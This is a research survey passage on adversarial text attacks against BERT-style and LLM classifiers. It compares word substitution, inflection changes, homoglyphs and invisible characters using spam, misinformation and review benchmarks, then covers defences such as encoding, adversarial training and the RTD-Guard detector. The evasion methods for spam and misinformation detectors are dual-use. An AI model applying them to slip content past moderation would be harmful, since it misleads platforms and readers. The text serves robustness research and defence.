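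### Where automatic scores mislead

Garg and Ramakrishnan's results include a clear failure of the sentence-similarity score. On short film reviews with BERT as the target, BAE's combined mode (replacing and inserting) averaged 0.917 for similarity, against 0.871 for replacement alone. Human raters mostly favoured replacement alone. On one dataset, they rated the combined mode 3.71 for naturalness and replacement alone 3.91. On all three datasets, they labelled the combined mode's texts correctly less often, by 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence against relying on the encoder to check meaning.

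The score can also rank two attacks in the wrong order. On Yelp reviews, Li and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.78 for CLARE and 0.70 for TextFooler, but people in the survey, which included Yelp reviews, thought TextFooler preserved meaning better. The comparison is rough because the texts and settings differed, but the gap in human ratings is large.

Automatic grammar checks miss many of the errors that people see. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the survey's altered texts, while people saw new errors in more than twice that share. The tool is better at catching errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack, Morris and colleagues found 328 cases like "can't compares", where the verb should have been in its base form, compared with 25 in the originals. Their stricter attack used LanguageTool as a filter, so its reported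 rate of zero grammatical errors means only that the tool found none.

Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, has the opposite weakness. It can be high for text that people find natural. "The folks was there" is ordinary speech for some people, but a model trained mostly on standard English will give "was" a low probability after "folks". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that even models far larger than GPT-2 favour standard forms. An attack that rejects high-perplexity text would therefore tend to reject dialect that sounds natural to its speakers.

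Altered text can have low perplexity even when its meaning has changed. When Li and colleagues removed CLARE's similarity threshold, average similarity on AG News fell from 0.76 to 0.70, but perplexity rose only from 86.0 to 86.8, and the number of added grammar errors fell slightly.

For changed encodings, perplexity doesn't describe what a reader sees at all. Suppose a language model splits "A warm and funny film" into five tokens and gives each a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is then 10. If a foreign lookalike letter breaks "funny" into three rare tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each, and the other four tokens keep their probabilities, the perplexity becomes

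$$\exp\left(-\frac{4\ln 0.1 + 3\ln 0.0001}{7}\right) \approx 193.$$

The probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is general. The sentence on the screen reads as fluently as before, but it gets a score that would normally indicate nearly unreadable text.

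## How often each kind of change succeeds

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li and colleagues report accuracies on Yelp that imply a success rate of 94.7%. The separate group behind CLARE, Li and colleagues, ran BERT-ATTACK on Yelp themselves and measured 71.8%. On AG News the two rates are 88.7% and 63.4%. The experiments differed in at least four ways:

- Length: CLARE's designers used only texts of up to 100 tokens, while the Yelp reviews in the original tests average 157 words.
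- Similarity: they required every change to keep the surrounding 15 words similar to the original. BERT-ATTACK's designers applied a threshold of their own to the finished texts.
- Punctuation: they left it in, because they had found that removing it makes the target model easier to fool.
- Target model: each group fine-tuned its own copy of BERT.

No one seems to have varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each one contributes is unknown. Length may matter on Yelp, since a longer review has more words to replace, but it can't explain the gap on AG News, where the texts average 43 words in one paper and 46 in the other. The similarity requirement is a more likely cause there. With that requirement, BERT-ATTACK changed 7.9% of the words in its successful samples, compared with 15.4% in the original tests, which would make sense if the requirement stopped the attack on texts that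 needed many changes.

The success rates of other attacks vary just as much between papers. TextFooler's success rate on AG News is 86.7% according to the accuracies in the *BERT-ATTACK* paper, 56.1% in the CLARE paper and 50.6% in Zhan and colleagues' study. The CLARE paper reports success rates of 79.7% on Yelp and 79.1% on AG News for its own attack, but Lei and colleagues, who compared CLARE with PLAT, measured 97.3% and 68.0%. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between methods within a single paper, so a ranking is only meaningful if the attacks were tested under the same conditions.

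### Word replacement under one protocol

The CLARE paper compares its attack with rival attacks on the same 1,000 texts per task, using the same BERT classifier and local similarity filter. The second row of the table is a version of TextFooler to which the paper adds a GPT-2 model to reject unsuitable words.

| Attack | Yelp: success | Words changed | Perplexity | AG News: success | Words changed | Perplexity |
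|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 |
| Unaltered text | – | – | 51.5 | – | – | 62.8 |

TextFooler fooled the classifier on more Yelp reviews than BERT-ATTACK did, but its texts had much higher perplexity and gained an average of 1.23 grammar errors, compared with 0.27 for BERT-ATTACK. When TextFooler was combined with GPT-2, its perplexity on Yelp was almost the same as BERT-ATTACK's, but it succeeded less than half as often. On reviews, the masked language model is therefore better at fooling the classifier with fluent text, while a synonym list does at least as well when fluency doesn't matter.

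TextFooler also did better on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, where it succeeded on 89.8% of texts and BERT-ATTACK on 87.8%. BERT-ATTACK did better on the other kinds of task, for example by 82.7% to 59.8% on MNLI. This is possibly because reviews depend on words such as "good" and "awful", which have many synonyms. The topic of a news item depends more on names and technical nouns, for which TextFooler's word vectors have few or no substitutes.

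The choice of task can matter more than the choice of attack. TextFooler's success rate was 89.8% on SST-2 but only 16.2% on QQP, where the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Part of that difference arose because, in tasks with two sentences, attacks could not change any word that appeared in both, and similar questions share many words.

CLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks in the table and changed the fewest words. Its designers chose its settings and ran the competing methods themselves, which could have favoured it. However, they repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds, plotting success against similarity and perplexity, and CLARE still had the best balance, which is stronger evidence than a result at any single setting.

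### How much success depends on the filters

CLARE normally accepts a word only if the masked language model gives it a high enough probability in the gap and the new text is similar enough to the original. Li and colleagues removed these two requirements in turn and attacked the same AG News items.

| Version of CLARE | Success | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
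| Both requirements | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| No similarity requirement | 82.4% | 6.9% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No probability requirement | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Without the probability requirement, the program drew 200 random tokens for each gap (testing the entire vocabulary would have taken too long) and kept those that passed the similarity check. On nearly every news item, some of these random words fooled the classifier. The success rate rose by 16.6 percentage points, while perplexity almost doubled and the number of added grammar errors quadrupled.

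Removing the similarity requirement raised success by only 3.3 points. So the probability requirement was the main limit on the attack's success, and the similarity check let many random words through, as Chiang and Lee's tests of such checks would suggest. A tester could raise CLARE's success rate above 95% by accepting worse text, without improving its search.

### Changed words and changed encodings in spam messages

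*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* compares the two kinds of change on the same material. The researchers altered a few hundred spam messages and sent them to three groups of detectors: seven public models, three phone apps and seven classifiers they had trained themselves. The table shows the average share of the spam each group still caught.

| Detectors | Unaltered | Words replaced | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
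|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | 92.0% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 40.7% |
| Phone apps | 82.5% | 71.1% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| Researchers' classifiers | 82.4% | 45.5% | 37.1% | 29.5% |

Homoglyphs were the most effective change in all three groups. They halved the number of messages the apps caught, while word replacement reduced it by about one-seventh. Invisible characters were much less consistent. They were barely more effective than word replacement against the public models, but nearly as effective as homoglyphs against the apps.

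The researchers' own BERT classifier caught 99.0% of the unaltered spam, 97.2% with words replaced and 94.9% with invisible characters inserted, but only 41.3% with homoglyphs inserted. Its tokeniser probably discards invisible characters but not foreign letters.

Five of the seven classifiers had exactly the same detection rate for invisible characters as for homoglyphs. Most of these probably treat each word as one unit, so any change to its stored characters, whatever its type, makes the word unfamiliar. A visible change can have the same effect. Inserting an ordinary space into words lowered the public models' average to 61.4%, further than invisible characters did.

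The comparison probably understates what word replacement can do. The program took its substitutes from a space of word vectors, not from a masked language model, and could change only words on a list of 500 words common in spam. It also had to leave links and phone numbers unchanged, and these may have been enough for some detectors to recognise the message as spam.

### A benchmark for misinformation classifiers

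*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for comparing attacks on classifiers that flag unreliable text. It has four tasks with about 400 test texts each: news articles from strongly partisan outlets, single sentences of propaganda, claims paired with evidence, and Twitter threads that may spread a rumour.

BODEGA doesn't set a minimum similarity and then count successes. Instead, it gives each altered text $x'$ a score that combines the two:

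$$\text{score}(x, x') = C \times S \times \left(1 - \frac{d(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}\right).$$

$C$ is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the similarity in meaning between the two texts, rated from 0 to 1 by a language model called BLEURT. In the last factor, $d$ is the smallest number of character additions, removals or replacements that turns one text into the other, and $|x|$ is the length of a text in characters. An attack can't score well by changing decisions with unrecognisable text. One attack, which paraphrases entire texts, changed 82% of the decisions on news articles, but its average $S$ was 0.09 and its final score was 0.00.

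Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers. The table shows the results for four of the attacks, averaged over the classifiers. DeepWordBug, an attack from 2018, makes visible spelling changes by adding, removing, replacing or swapping letters. In each cell, the first figure is the share of decisions changed and the second is the average similarity of meaning in those cases.

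| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | BAE | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 90%; 0.63 | 77%; 0.46 | 60%; 0.61 | 33%; 0.78 |
| Propaganda | 72%; 0.69 | 72%; 0.65 | 21%; 0.71 | 26%; 0.79 |
| Claims with evidence | 83%; 0.72 | 70%; 0.70 | 53%; 0.69 | 31%; 0.83 |
| Rumours | 62%; 0.42 | 46%; 0.44 | 24%; 0.42 | 19%; 0.70 |

These shares include cases where the classifier was wrong at first and the change made it right, so they are not success rates in the usual sense. Some of the classifiers were wrong quite often. BERT-ATTACK had the highest overall score on every task except propaganda, where a genetic algorithm scored slightly higher but needed 887 queries per sentence, compared with 76 for BERT-ATTACK. Spelling changes preserved meaning best but changed far fewer decisions.

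The gap between BERT-ATTACK and BAE is surprising, since both replace words with BERT's suggestions. Przybyła and colleagues attribute it to smaller implementation details. One plausible cause is a stricter similarity filter in BAE. They used the OpenAttack toolkit's version of BERT-ATTACK without the slow step for words that BERT splits into pieces. The toolkit's antonym filter is off by default, so the attack may flip some predictions by reversing the text's meaning.

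Eighty of BERT-ATTACK's samples were checked by hand, the 20 with the highest automatic scores from each task. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumours and five were claims with evidence. In one of those claims, the attack changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987 but left the evidence unchanged, which made a true claim false. Because the 80 samples were the highest-scoring ones, the share with changed meaning is probably higher among all samples.

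### When people judge the winners

The public CheckThat! 2024 competition used BODEGA to compare new attacks. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* that six teams attacked three classifiers on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth task about COVID-19. Two teams that replaced words took the top two places in the automatic ranking, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.71. The team that used only homoglyphs came last, with 0.35.

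People then judged 100 successful samples from each team. The samples came from the task with claims and evidence, and the target was a RoBERTa classifier that the organisers had trained to resist BERT-ATTACK. The last column is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often each team changed the decision while keeping the meaning.

| Team | Main changes | Decisions changed | Judged to keep the meaning | Both (estimate) |
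|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Homoglyphs or a language model's substitutes | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Homoglyphs and split words | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | A masked language model's words | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Several word-replacement attacks in turn | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | RoBERTa's words, with beam search | 100% | 7% | 7% |

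The three teams that relied only on new words changed every decision, but people accepted few of the results. OpenFact's program often altered times and places. TextTrojaners chose words that fit the context without considering the word they replaced, much as BAE does when it masks the original word. BLEURT scores for meaning barely reflected the problem. OpenFact's samples averaged 0.82 and SINAI's 0.89, although people accepted 11% of OpenFact's samples and 99% of SINAI's.

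Checking claims against evidence is the hardest of the tasks for word replacement, because changing a single name or date can make a true claim false. The order might be different for film reviews. Homoglyphs flipped far fewer decisions on the other tasks. Against an ordinary BERT classifier, SINAI's program changed 97% of decisions on claims with evidence, 43% on propaganda, 27% on partisan news and 14% on rumours. OpenFact's program changed between 78% and 100% on all four tasks.

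Length probably explains much of SINAI's decline. A claim and its evidence depend on a few words, whereas a news article repeats its message in many sentences. SINAI's program altered so few characters in the articles that their character similarity rounds to 1.00. Altering more characters might have worked more often. The organisers also point out that neither evaluation measured whether readers would distrust text with oddly shaped letters. Some of SINAI's homoglyphs were visibly different from the original letters, such as the digit "1" for the letter "l".

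### Where inflection fits

The CLARE comparison, BODEGA, CheckThat! and the spam study don't include an attack that changes only inflections, so they provide no ranking for MORPHEUS. The MNLI results for MORPHEUS and BERT-ATTACK come from separate papers, so the exact size of the gap between them is not very reliable. But the gap is at least 56 points, more than twice the difference between the two measurements of BERT-ATTACK on Yelp.

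BODEGA contains some indirect evidence that inflection matters. In 9 of the 80 samples that Przybyła and colleagues checked by hand, BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, had made only a grammatical change. In one of these, replacing "explain" with "explained" in "their attempt to explain it away" changed the classifier's decision about whether the sentence was propaganda. Some of BERT-ATTACK's successes therefore come from the kind of change that MORPHEUS makes deliberately.

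### Samples made for one model and tried on another

All these rates assume the tester can query the target model. A tester who can't may attack a similar model and hope the samples transfer to the target. Li and colleagues tested this with BERT-ATTACK, using an LSTM for film reviews and an older network called ESIM for sentence pairs. Their results are accuracies, so a lower figure means more samples transferred. The column for unaltered text comes from their main results.

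| Task | Model tested | Unaltered | Samples made for the older network | Samples made for BERT | Samples made for large BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | – | 78% | 75% |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 83% | – | 71% |
| IMDB | Large BERT | 98.2% | 87% | 86% | – |
| MNLI | ESIM | 76.2% | – | 59% | 60% |
| MNLI | BERT | 85.1% | 60% | – | 45% |
| MNLI | Large BERT | 86.4% | 59% | 43% | – |

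On IMDB reviews, samples made for BERT overturned about 12% of large BERT's correct answers. When BERT-ATTACK queried large BERT directly, it overturned 87%. Most of the attack's success on IMDB therefore comes from fitting its changes to one model. On MNLI, samples made for BERT overturned about 50% of large BERT's correct answers, and samples made for large BERT overturned about 47% of BERT's.

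Samples transferred better between the two BERT models than between either of them and ESIM, as one would expect of models with similar training and the same way of splitting text. Transfer can also be uneven. On IMDB, samples made for large BERT overturned about 22% of BERT's correct answers, nearly twice the rate in the other direction. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* cites earlier research that also found this asymmetry, and found that the way models split text affected transfer most, ahead of their architecture and size.

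The MNLI figures probably exaggerate transfer, because BERT-ATTACK seems to change the correct label of some sentence pairs. The table counts the new label as an error, so two models that both classify such a pair correctly would seem to share a weakness.

### Large language models as targets

Larger models aren't consistently harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the score of the most successful attack against each classifier. In each cell, the first figure is for attacks meant to change the classifier's decision in any way, and the second is for attacks meant to make unreliable text pass as reliable.

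| Task | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.60; 0.57 | 0.55; 0.57 | 0.45; 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50; 0.50 | 0.50; 0.55 | 0.44; 0.53 |
| Claims with evidence | 0.53; 0.41 | 0.57; 0.50 | 0.58; 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20; 0.39 | 0.30; 0.41 | 0.21; 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that large language models are often more vulnerable than BERT, citing attacks that were up to 27% more successful. That figure comes from the second kind of attack on claims with evidence, where the score was 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against a large language model. Under the first kind of attack, however, the larger Gemma was more robust than BERT on news and propaganda, about equal on rumours and more vulnerable only on claims. On partisan news it was clearly the most robust model by both measures, and the best attack needed 1,561 queries per text against it, compared with 648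 against BERT.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers trained the Gemma models with a method that adjusts only a small share of the parameters. The standard and large versions of BERT allow a cleaner comparison. On IMDB, BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 87.5% of reviews against the standard version and 87.4% against the large one.

Newer tests show larger differences between models, but under tighter limits. Guo and colleagues (2026) gave attacks 200 queries and showed them only the predicted label. On Yelp, these attacks succeeded about half as often against a GPT-4o mini model as against BERT. BODEGA sets no limit on queries and lets attacks see the classifier's confidence, so an attack can make up for a stronger target by searching longer. Fine-tuning a small Qwen2.5 model also roughly halved the success of Liang and colleagues' attack.

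### Large language models as writers of adversarial text

A large language model can also rewrite a text without a fixed list of candidates for each word. In CheckThat! 2024, the TurQUaz team tried Llama 3 and Mistral 7B in three ways. They asked a model to paraphrase the text, to pick the words worth changing, or to write an altered version that a second model checked before use. According to Przybyła and colleagues, none of these did better than the team's genetic algorithm, which replaced characters and split words. The team thought fine-tuning the models for the task could help.

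The MMU_NLP team had a language model suggest a similar word for each word that affected the classifier's decision. The team's character changes seemed to work better than these word substitutions. Both teams used models that are weak by 2026 standards, so their results are poor evidence of what current models could do.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) describes a more systematic test. It uses BODEGA's four tasks and the same four types of classifier, from an LSTM to the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. Researchers can therefore compare a language model's rewrites with BERT-ATTACK's substitutions on the same texts. People would probably need to check the results, though, because BLEURT did not detect OpenFact's changes to dates and places.

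## How classifiers are made more robust to these changes

Because BERT's vocabulary has unrelated entries for "take" and "took", one defence is to rewrite the text so that both forms share an entry. Researchers have also trained classifiers on altered texts, built programs that detect such texts, and tried to prove that certain changes can't affect the label.

### Separating words from their endings

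Tan and colleagues proposed Base-Inflection Encoding as a defence against MORPHEUS. Before BERT's tokeniser splits the text, a program tags each word with its part of speech, then replaces every noun, verb and adjective with its base form and adds a symbol for any inflection. The table shows the result for the question about the suspended team and for MORPHEUS's altered version, assuming the program tags every word correctly.

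| Original word | Encoded as | Altered word | Encoded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | be + third-person singular | are | be + plural present |
| suspended | suspend + past participle | suspended | suspend + past participle |
| team | team | team | team |
| scheduled | schedule + past participle | schedule | schedule |
| return | return | returned | return + past tense |

The two questions differ in three words before encoding, but only in their symbols afterwards. The usual tokeniser then splits the encoded text, so the method can still handle rare words.

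Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without the encoding and ran MORPHEUS separately against each model, so the attack could adapt to the defence. The scores below are F1 for SQuAD questions and accuracy for MNLI sentence pairs. The last row uses kinds of text that the MNLI training data doesn't include.

| Test set | Standard: unaltered | Standard: MORPHEUS | Encoded: unaltered | Encoded: MORPHEUS |
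|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 74.58 | 61.37 | 74.50 | 71.33 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 72.75 | 59.32 | 72.71 | 69.23 |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 83.44 | 58.70 | 83.01 | 76.11 |
| MNLI, new kinds of text | 83.59 | 59.75 | 83.50 | 76.64 |

On MNLI, the classification task, the encoding cut the attack's success rate from about 30% to 8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs by less than half a point.

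Much of the remaining damage on MNLI came from changes to the inflection symbols. When Tan and colleagues replaced them all with one meaningless symbol, accuracy under attack rose from 76.11% to 80.17%. That symbol still shows whether a word has an inflection, so MORPHEUS could still change the input a little. Tagging errors probably account for some of the other damage.

Translation needs the grammatical details more. With the full symbols, an English-to-German model had a BLEU score of 29.61 on unaltered text and 17.77 under MORPHEUS, a 40% drop. With the meaningless symbol, it scored 28.14 and 20.91. The full-symbol model did better on both than a standard model, which scored 29.13 and 14.71, and it finished training after 20,000 updates, compared with 28,000 for the standard model.

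The encoding may also help with real dialects. Tan and colleagues trained BERT on standard English with and without the encoding, then measured how well each version predicted hidden words in interviews with African Americans and in posts from a Singaporean forum. The encoded version's perplexity settled at 50% to 65% of the standard version's. This is indirect evidence, because the researchers had few labelled tasks in either dialect and could not test whether the model gave better answers.

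The method depends on the tagging program, which must handle the kind of text that confuses such programs. In "it could turns out even better", the program tagged "turns" as an uninflected noun, so the word was left whole. Its accuracy of 97.2% was measured on *Wall Street Journal* articles and may be lower on learners' English. The encoding also makes the input longer, though by less than a factor of two in English. It does not protect against word substitutions, such as "comic" for "funny", which pass through unchanged.

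### Giving different characters the same code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, apply a similar idea to misspellings. They group words with their possible misspellings and give each group a single code. The classifier receives only the codes, so a typo that stays within its group is guaranteed not to change the input or the prediction. This holds for any type of classifier, including BERT. However, two different words can share a possible misspelling, and if they are put in one group, the classifier can't tell them apart. Larger groups therefore protect against more typos but discard more meaning.

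To counter changed encodings, a program can clean the text before the tokeniser reads it. The simplest step is deleting invisible characters. Standard Unicode normalisation leaves most homoglyphs unchanged, so replacing them requires a separate table of lookalikes. Using such a table regardless of language would damage ordinary Russian text. Deleting every invisible character would also cause errors in languages such as Persian, where some of these characters control how letters join.

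ByT5, which reads bytes, did well in the tokeniser comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues. But a homoglyph has different bytes from the letter it resembles, so a byte-level model has to learn to treat the two alike. Byte sequences are also several times longer than sequences of words and word pieces, so they take longer to process.

A more direct defense is to have the model read an image of the text. Two texts that render identically then give the model the same input, so it must give the same answer. This works against all four classes of encoding change, provided that the defender's program renders the text as the reader's screen does. It takes extra computation and risks misreading letters, for instance in an unusual font. Eger and colleagues tried a milder version against VIPER, their program that replaces letters with visible lookalikes, by giving models character vectors derived from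 images. None of these methods helps when an attack uses ordinary letters to write a different word.

### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. If $A(x)$ is a set of altered versions of the text $x$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the total loss small:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(y, f_{\theta}(x)) + \sum_{x' \in A(x)} L(y, f_{\theta}(x')) \Big].$$

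Attacking every training text with MORPHEUS would take a very large number of queries, so Tan and colleagues instead counted how often each inflection appeared in the samples that had lowered a model's score. They then made four altered versions of each training text by giving its nouns, verbs and adjectives random inflections, drawn with those frequencies. This requires no queries during training. The frequencies came from attacks on the test questions, which may have given the defence a slight advantage in later tests.

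The researchers trained SpanBERT, the question-answering model, for one further epoch (one pass through the enlarged training data) and then for three more. The next table gives its F1 scores on answerable questions. The "old samples" are those MORPHEUS made for the original model, and the "new samples" come from running MORPHEUS again on the retrained one.

| Model | Unaltered | Old samples | New samples |
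|---|---|---|---|
| Original SpanBERT | 88.52 | 69.47 | – |
| After one epoch | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| After four epochs | 86.15 | 84.93 | 82.92 |

MORPHEUS cut the original model's score by 21.52%. After one epoch of adversarial fine-tuning, a new attack cut the score by only 4.65%, though the score on unaltered questions had fallen by 1.7 points. The loss was 1.87% on the old adversarial samples, which were generated against the original model. The new samples are the fairer test because a real attacker would query the model in use.

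The same training helped a translation model less. After one epoch, MORPHEUS lowered the model's BLEU score by 21% instead of about 52%, but the score on unaltered sentences dropped from 43.16 to 39.84. Tan and colleagues describe the method as treating a symptom, since it has to be repeated for each dataset used to train the model. They considered correcting the grammar first, but this would require a second model and roughly double the computation for every answer.

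In their encoding paper, Tan and colleagues compared adversarial training with Base-Inflection Encoding on BERT. They trained both models for one extra epoch, using altered and original texts for adversarial training and only original texts for Base-Inflection Encoding.

| Test set | Adversarial training: unaltered | MORPHEUS | Encoding: unaltered | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 74.45 | 68.23 | 73.69 | 70.66 |
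| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 83.86 | 83.87 | 82.21 | 81.05 |
| MNLI, new kinds of text | 83.86 | 75.77 | 83.36 | 81.04 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects poorly against attacks on new kinds of text. One figure behind this conclusion is doubtful, because accuracy on familiar texts was 83.87% under attack and 83.86% without it, and an attack that keeps only harmful changes should not raise accuracy. The two accuracies on unaltered text are also identical, possibly because of a copying error.

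The extra epoch, even without altered text, also raised the encoded model's accuracy under attack on familiar MNLI texts from 76.11% to 81.05%. Tan and colleagues didn't report an extra epoch of ordinary training for standard BERT, so some of the gain from adversarial training may come from training longer.

Adversarial training has done less against replaced words. In *BERT-ATTACK*, training on the attack's own samples raised after-attack accuracy on MNLI from 7.9% to 23.1%. If accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed near its original 85%, the attack still overturned nearly three-quarters of the correct answers. Li and colleagues used adversarial training to lower the success rate of their attack, CLARE, against BERT by 18 points, with a 0.2-point loss of accuracy. They also found that CLARE's samples could improve accuracy when training data was scarce.

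The number of possible changes probably explains much of the difference. Four random versions of each training text include many of the possible inflections but only a few of the words that a masked language model can suggest, so a new search is likely to find words that the classifier has not seen in those positions. Some of the altered MNLI pairs may also no longer fit their original labels, so training on them may teach the classifier wrong answers.

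### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, a study from February 2026, tests how well training against one kind of change protects against others. It covers reward models, retrievers (which find passages that match a query) and rerankers (which put those passages in order). These models score texts instead of labelling them, so an attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage ranks first.

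The researchers added a penalty to the usual training loss. If $s(x)$ is the score of a text and $s(x')$ its score after a change, the loss for most kinds of change is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w \, \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model pays nothing if the change leaves the score alone or lowers it. For one method, the researchers shifted the word vectors slightly in a harmful direction instead of changing the text, and trained the model to perform its task despite the shift.

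Each cell in the reranker results gives the attack's success rate, followed by the average number of editing steps it needed, where available. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Trained against | Character and word edits | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2%; 122 | 93.8%; 88 | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 75.6%; 270 | 90.7%; 115 | 23.0% |
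| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2%; 202 | 91.4%; 111 | 21.8% |
| Shifted word vectors | 91.1%; 168 | 94.9%; 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2%; 112 | 95.9%; 83 | 0.2% |
| All four | 80.8%; 273 | 92.4%; 116 | 0.3% |

None of these models was trained on a masked language model's substitutions, but training on simple character and word edits still raised the number of swaps that such an attack needed from 88 to 115. The training therefore partly protected against another kind of small edit. It did not protect against inserted sentences, which fooled the reranker slightly more often afterward. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker a little easier to fool with swaps.

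The reward model behaved differently. Training on inserted sentences raised the number of masked-model swaps needed to fool it from 49 to 74, about as much as training on character and word edits did. Results from one type of model may not apply to another. Combining the training methods usually protected against the widest range of attacks and slightly improved the reranker's ordinary search results.

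The swaps still succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model in the study, because the attacks could score 256 candidates at each of 512 steps. That is about 131,000 per text, compared with the 200 queries that Guo and colleagues allowed. Extra steps matter more to an attacker who pays for each query. The success rates may also be too high, because dozens of substitutions could have made an irrelevant passage relevant to the query, and a high score would then be correct.

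The study does not include inflections or homoglyphs, and scoring models may respond to training differently from classifiers. The CheckThat! results provide a little evidence about classifiers, since three teams' word replacements changed every decision of a model trained to resist BERT-ATTACK.

### Detecting replaced words

A detector can protect a classifier without any retraining. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a language model called ELECTRA, which learns from a task closely related to masked-word prediction. A small masked language model fills gaps in a text, and ELECTRA learns to tell which words are original and which the small model has put in. Zhu and colleagues noticed that attacks which replace words leave the same kind of trace. Their method uses ELECTRA without further training:

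1. ELECTRA gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the classifier with the original input and with the masked version.
4. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes enough, the program reports an attack.

With $f_c$ for the probability of the class $c$ that the classifier first chose, and $x^m$ for the masked text, the test is

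$$\big(f_c(x) - f_c(x^m)\big)^2 > 0.09,$$

which corresponds to a change in probability of more than 0.3. In one news item, an attack had turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier chose "world" with a probability of 0.54 instead of the correct "science and technology". ELECTRA flagged the new words, along with an original one. With these masked, the classifier gave the correct class 0.96, so the probability of "world" had fallen to 0.04 at most. The squared change is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

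The second query matters because an unusual word is not proof of an attack. Masking a rare name in an ordinary text usually has little effect on the classifier. Earlier detectors often masked the words that most influenced the prediction, but in an unaltered review these may be the words that express the opinion. Masking several of them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on reviews and news items that four attacks had altered to fool BERT. The results below show the share of BAE-altered texts the detector catches when it also flags 10% of unaltered ones.

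| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 23.0% | 23.7% | 17.8% |
| Replacing rare words with common synonyms | 65.0% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 91.4% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Perplexity is a poor way to detect BAE's texts because BAE chooses words that have high probability under a language model. On AG News, the perplexity detector caught 69.5% of TextFooler's texts, which are less fluent. RTD-Guard beat six other detectors on all of its paper's three measures in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. It was also the fastest, taking 35 seconds to check 2,444 news items, compared with 384 seconds for the method that deletes each word in turn.

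A false-alarm rate of 10% would still burden moderators. If ten texts in every thousand were altered, RTD-Guard would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 99 ordinary ones, so roughly nine out of ten alerts would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

The attacks in these tests targeted only BERT, and an attack that also queried the detector might succeed more often. Zhu and colleagues did not test such an attack, or any inflection or encoding attacks. ELECTRA might well detect wrong inflections, but it could flag ordinary dialect for the same reason, so the detector should be tested on text by the speakers whom MORPHEUS was meant to represent. For other languages, the method needs a version of ELECTRA trained on that language.

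### When the detector becomes the target

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) examines a different weakness, in which altered text makes a detector report an attack while the classifier still gives the correct label. A moderator who sees an alarm alongside a correct label may conclude that the detector is unreliable and start to ignore it.

Rusert tested three detectors on four datasets of reviews and news. The detectors' accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the detector and dataset. The detector that replaces rare words with common synonyms lost an average of 62 points, and the other two lost 39 each. The classifiers became slightly more accurate. Short texts were the most vulnerable, probably because a small change affects a larger share of the text.

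These figures count every alarm as a mistake. None of the changes fooled the classifier, so the texts are not adversarial samples in the usual sense, and a platform that wants to catch misclassified posts would gain little from such alarms. One could still dispute the count, because someone had altered the texts.

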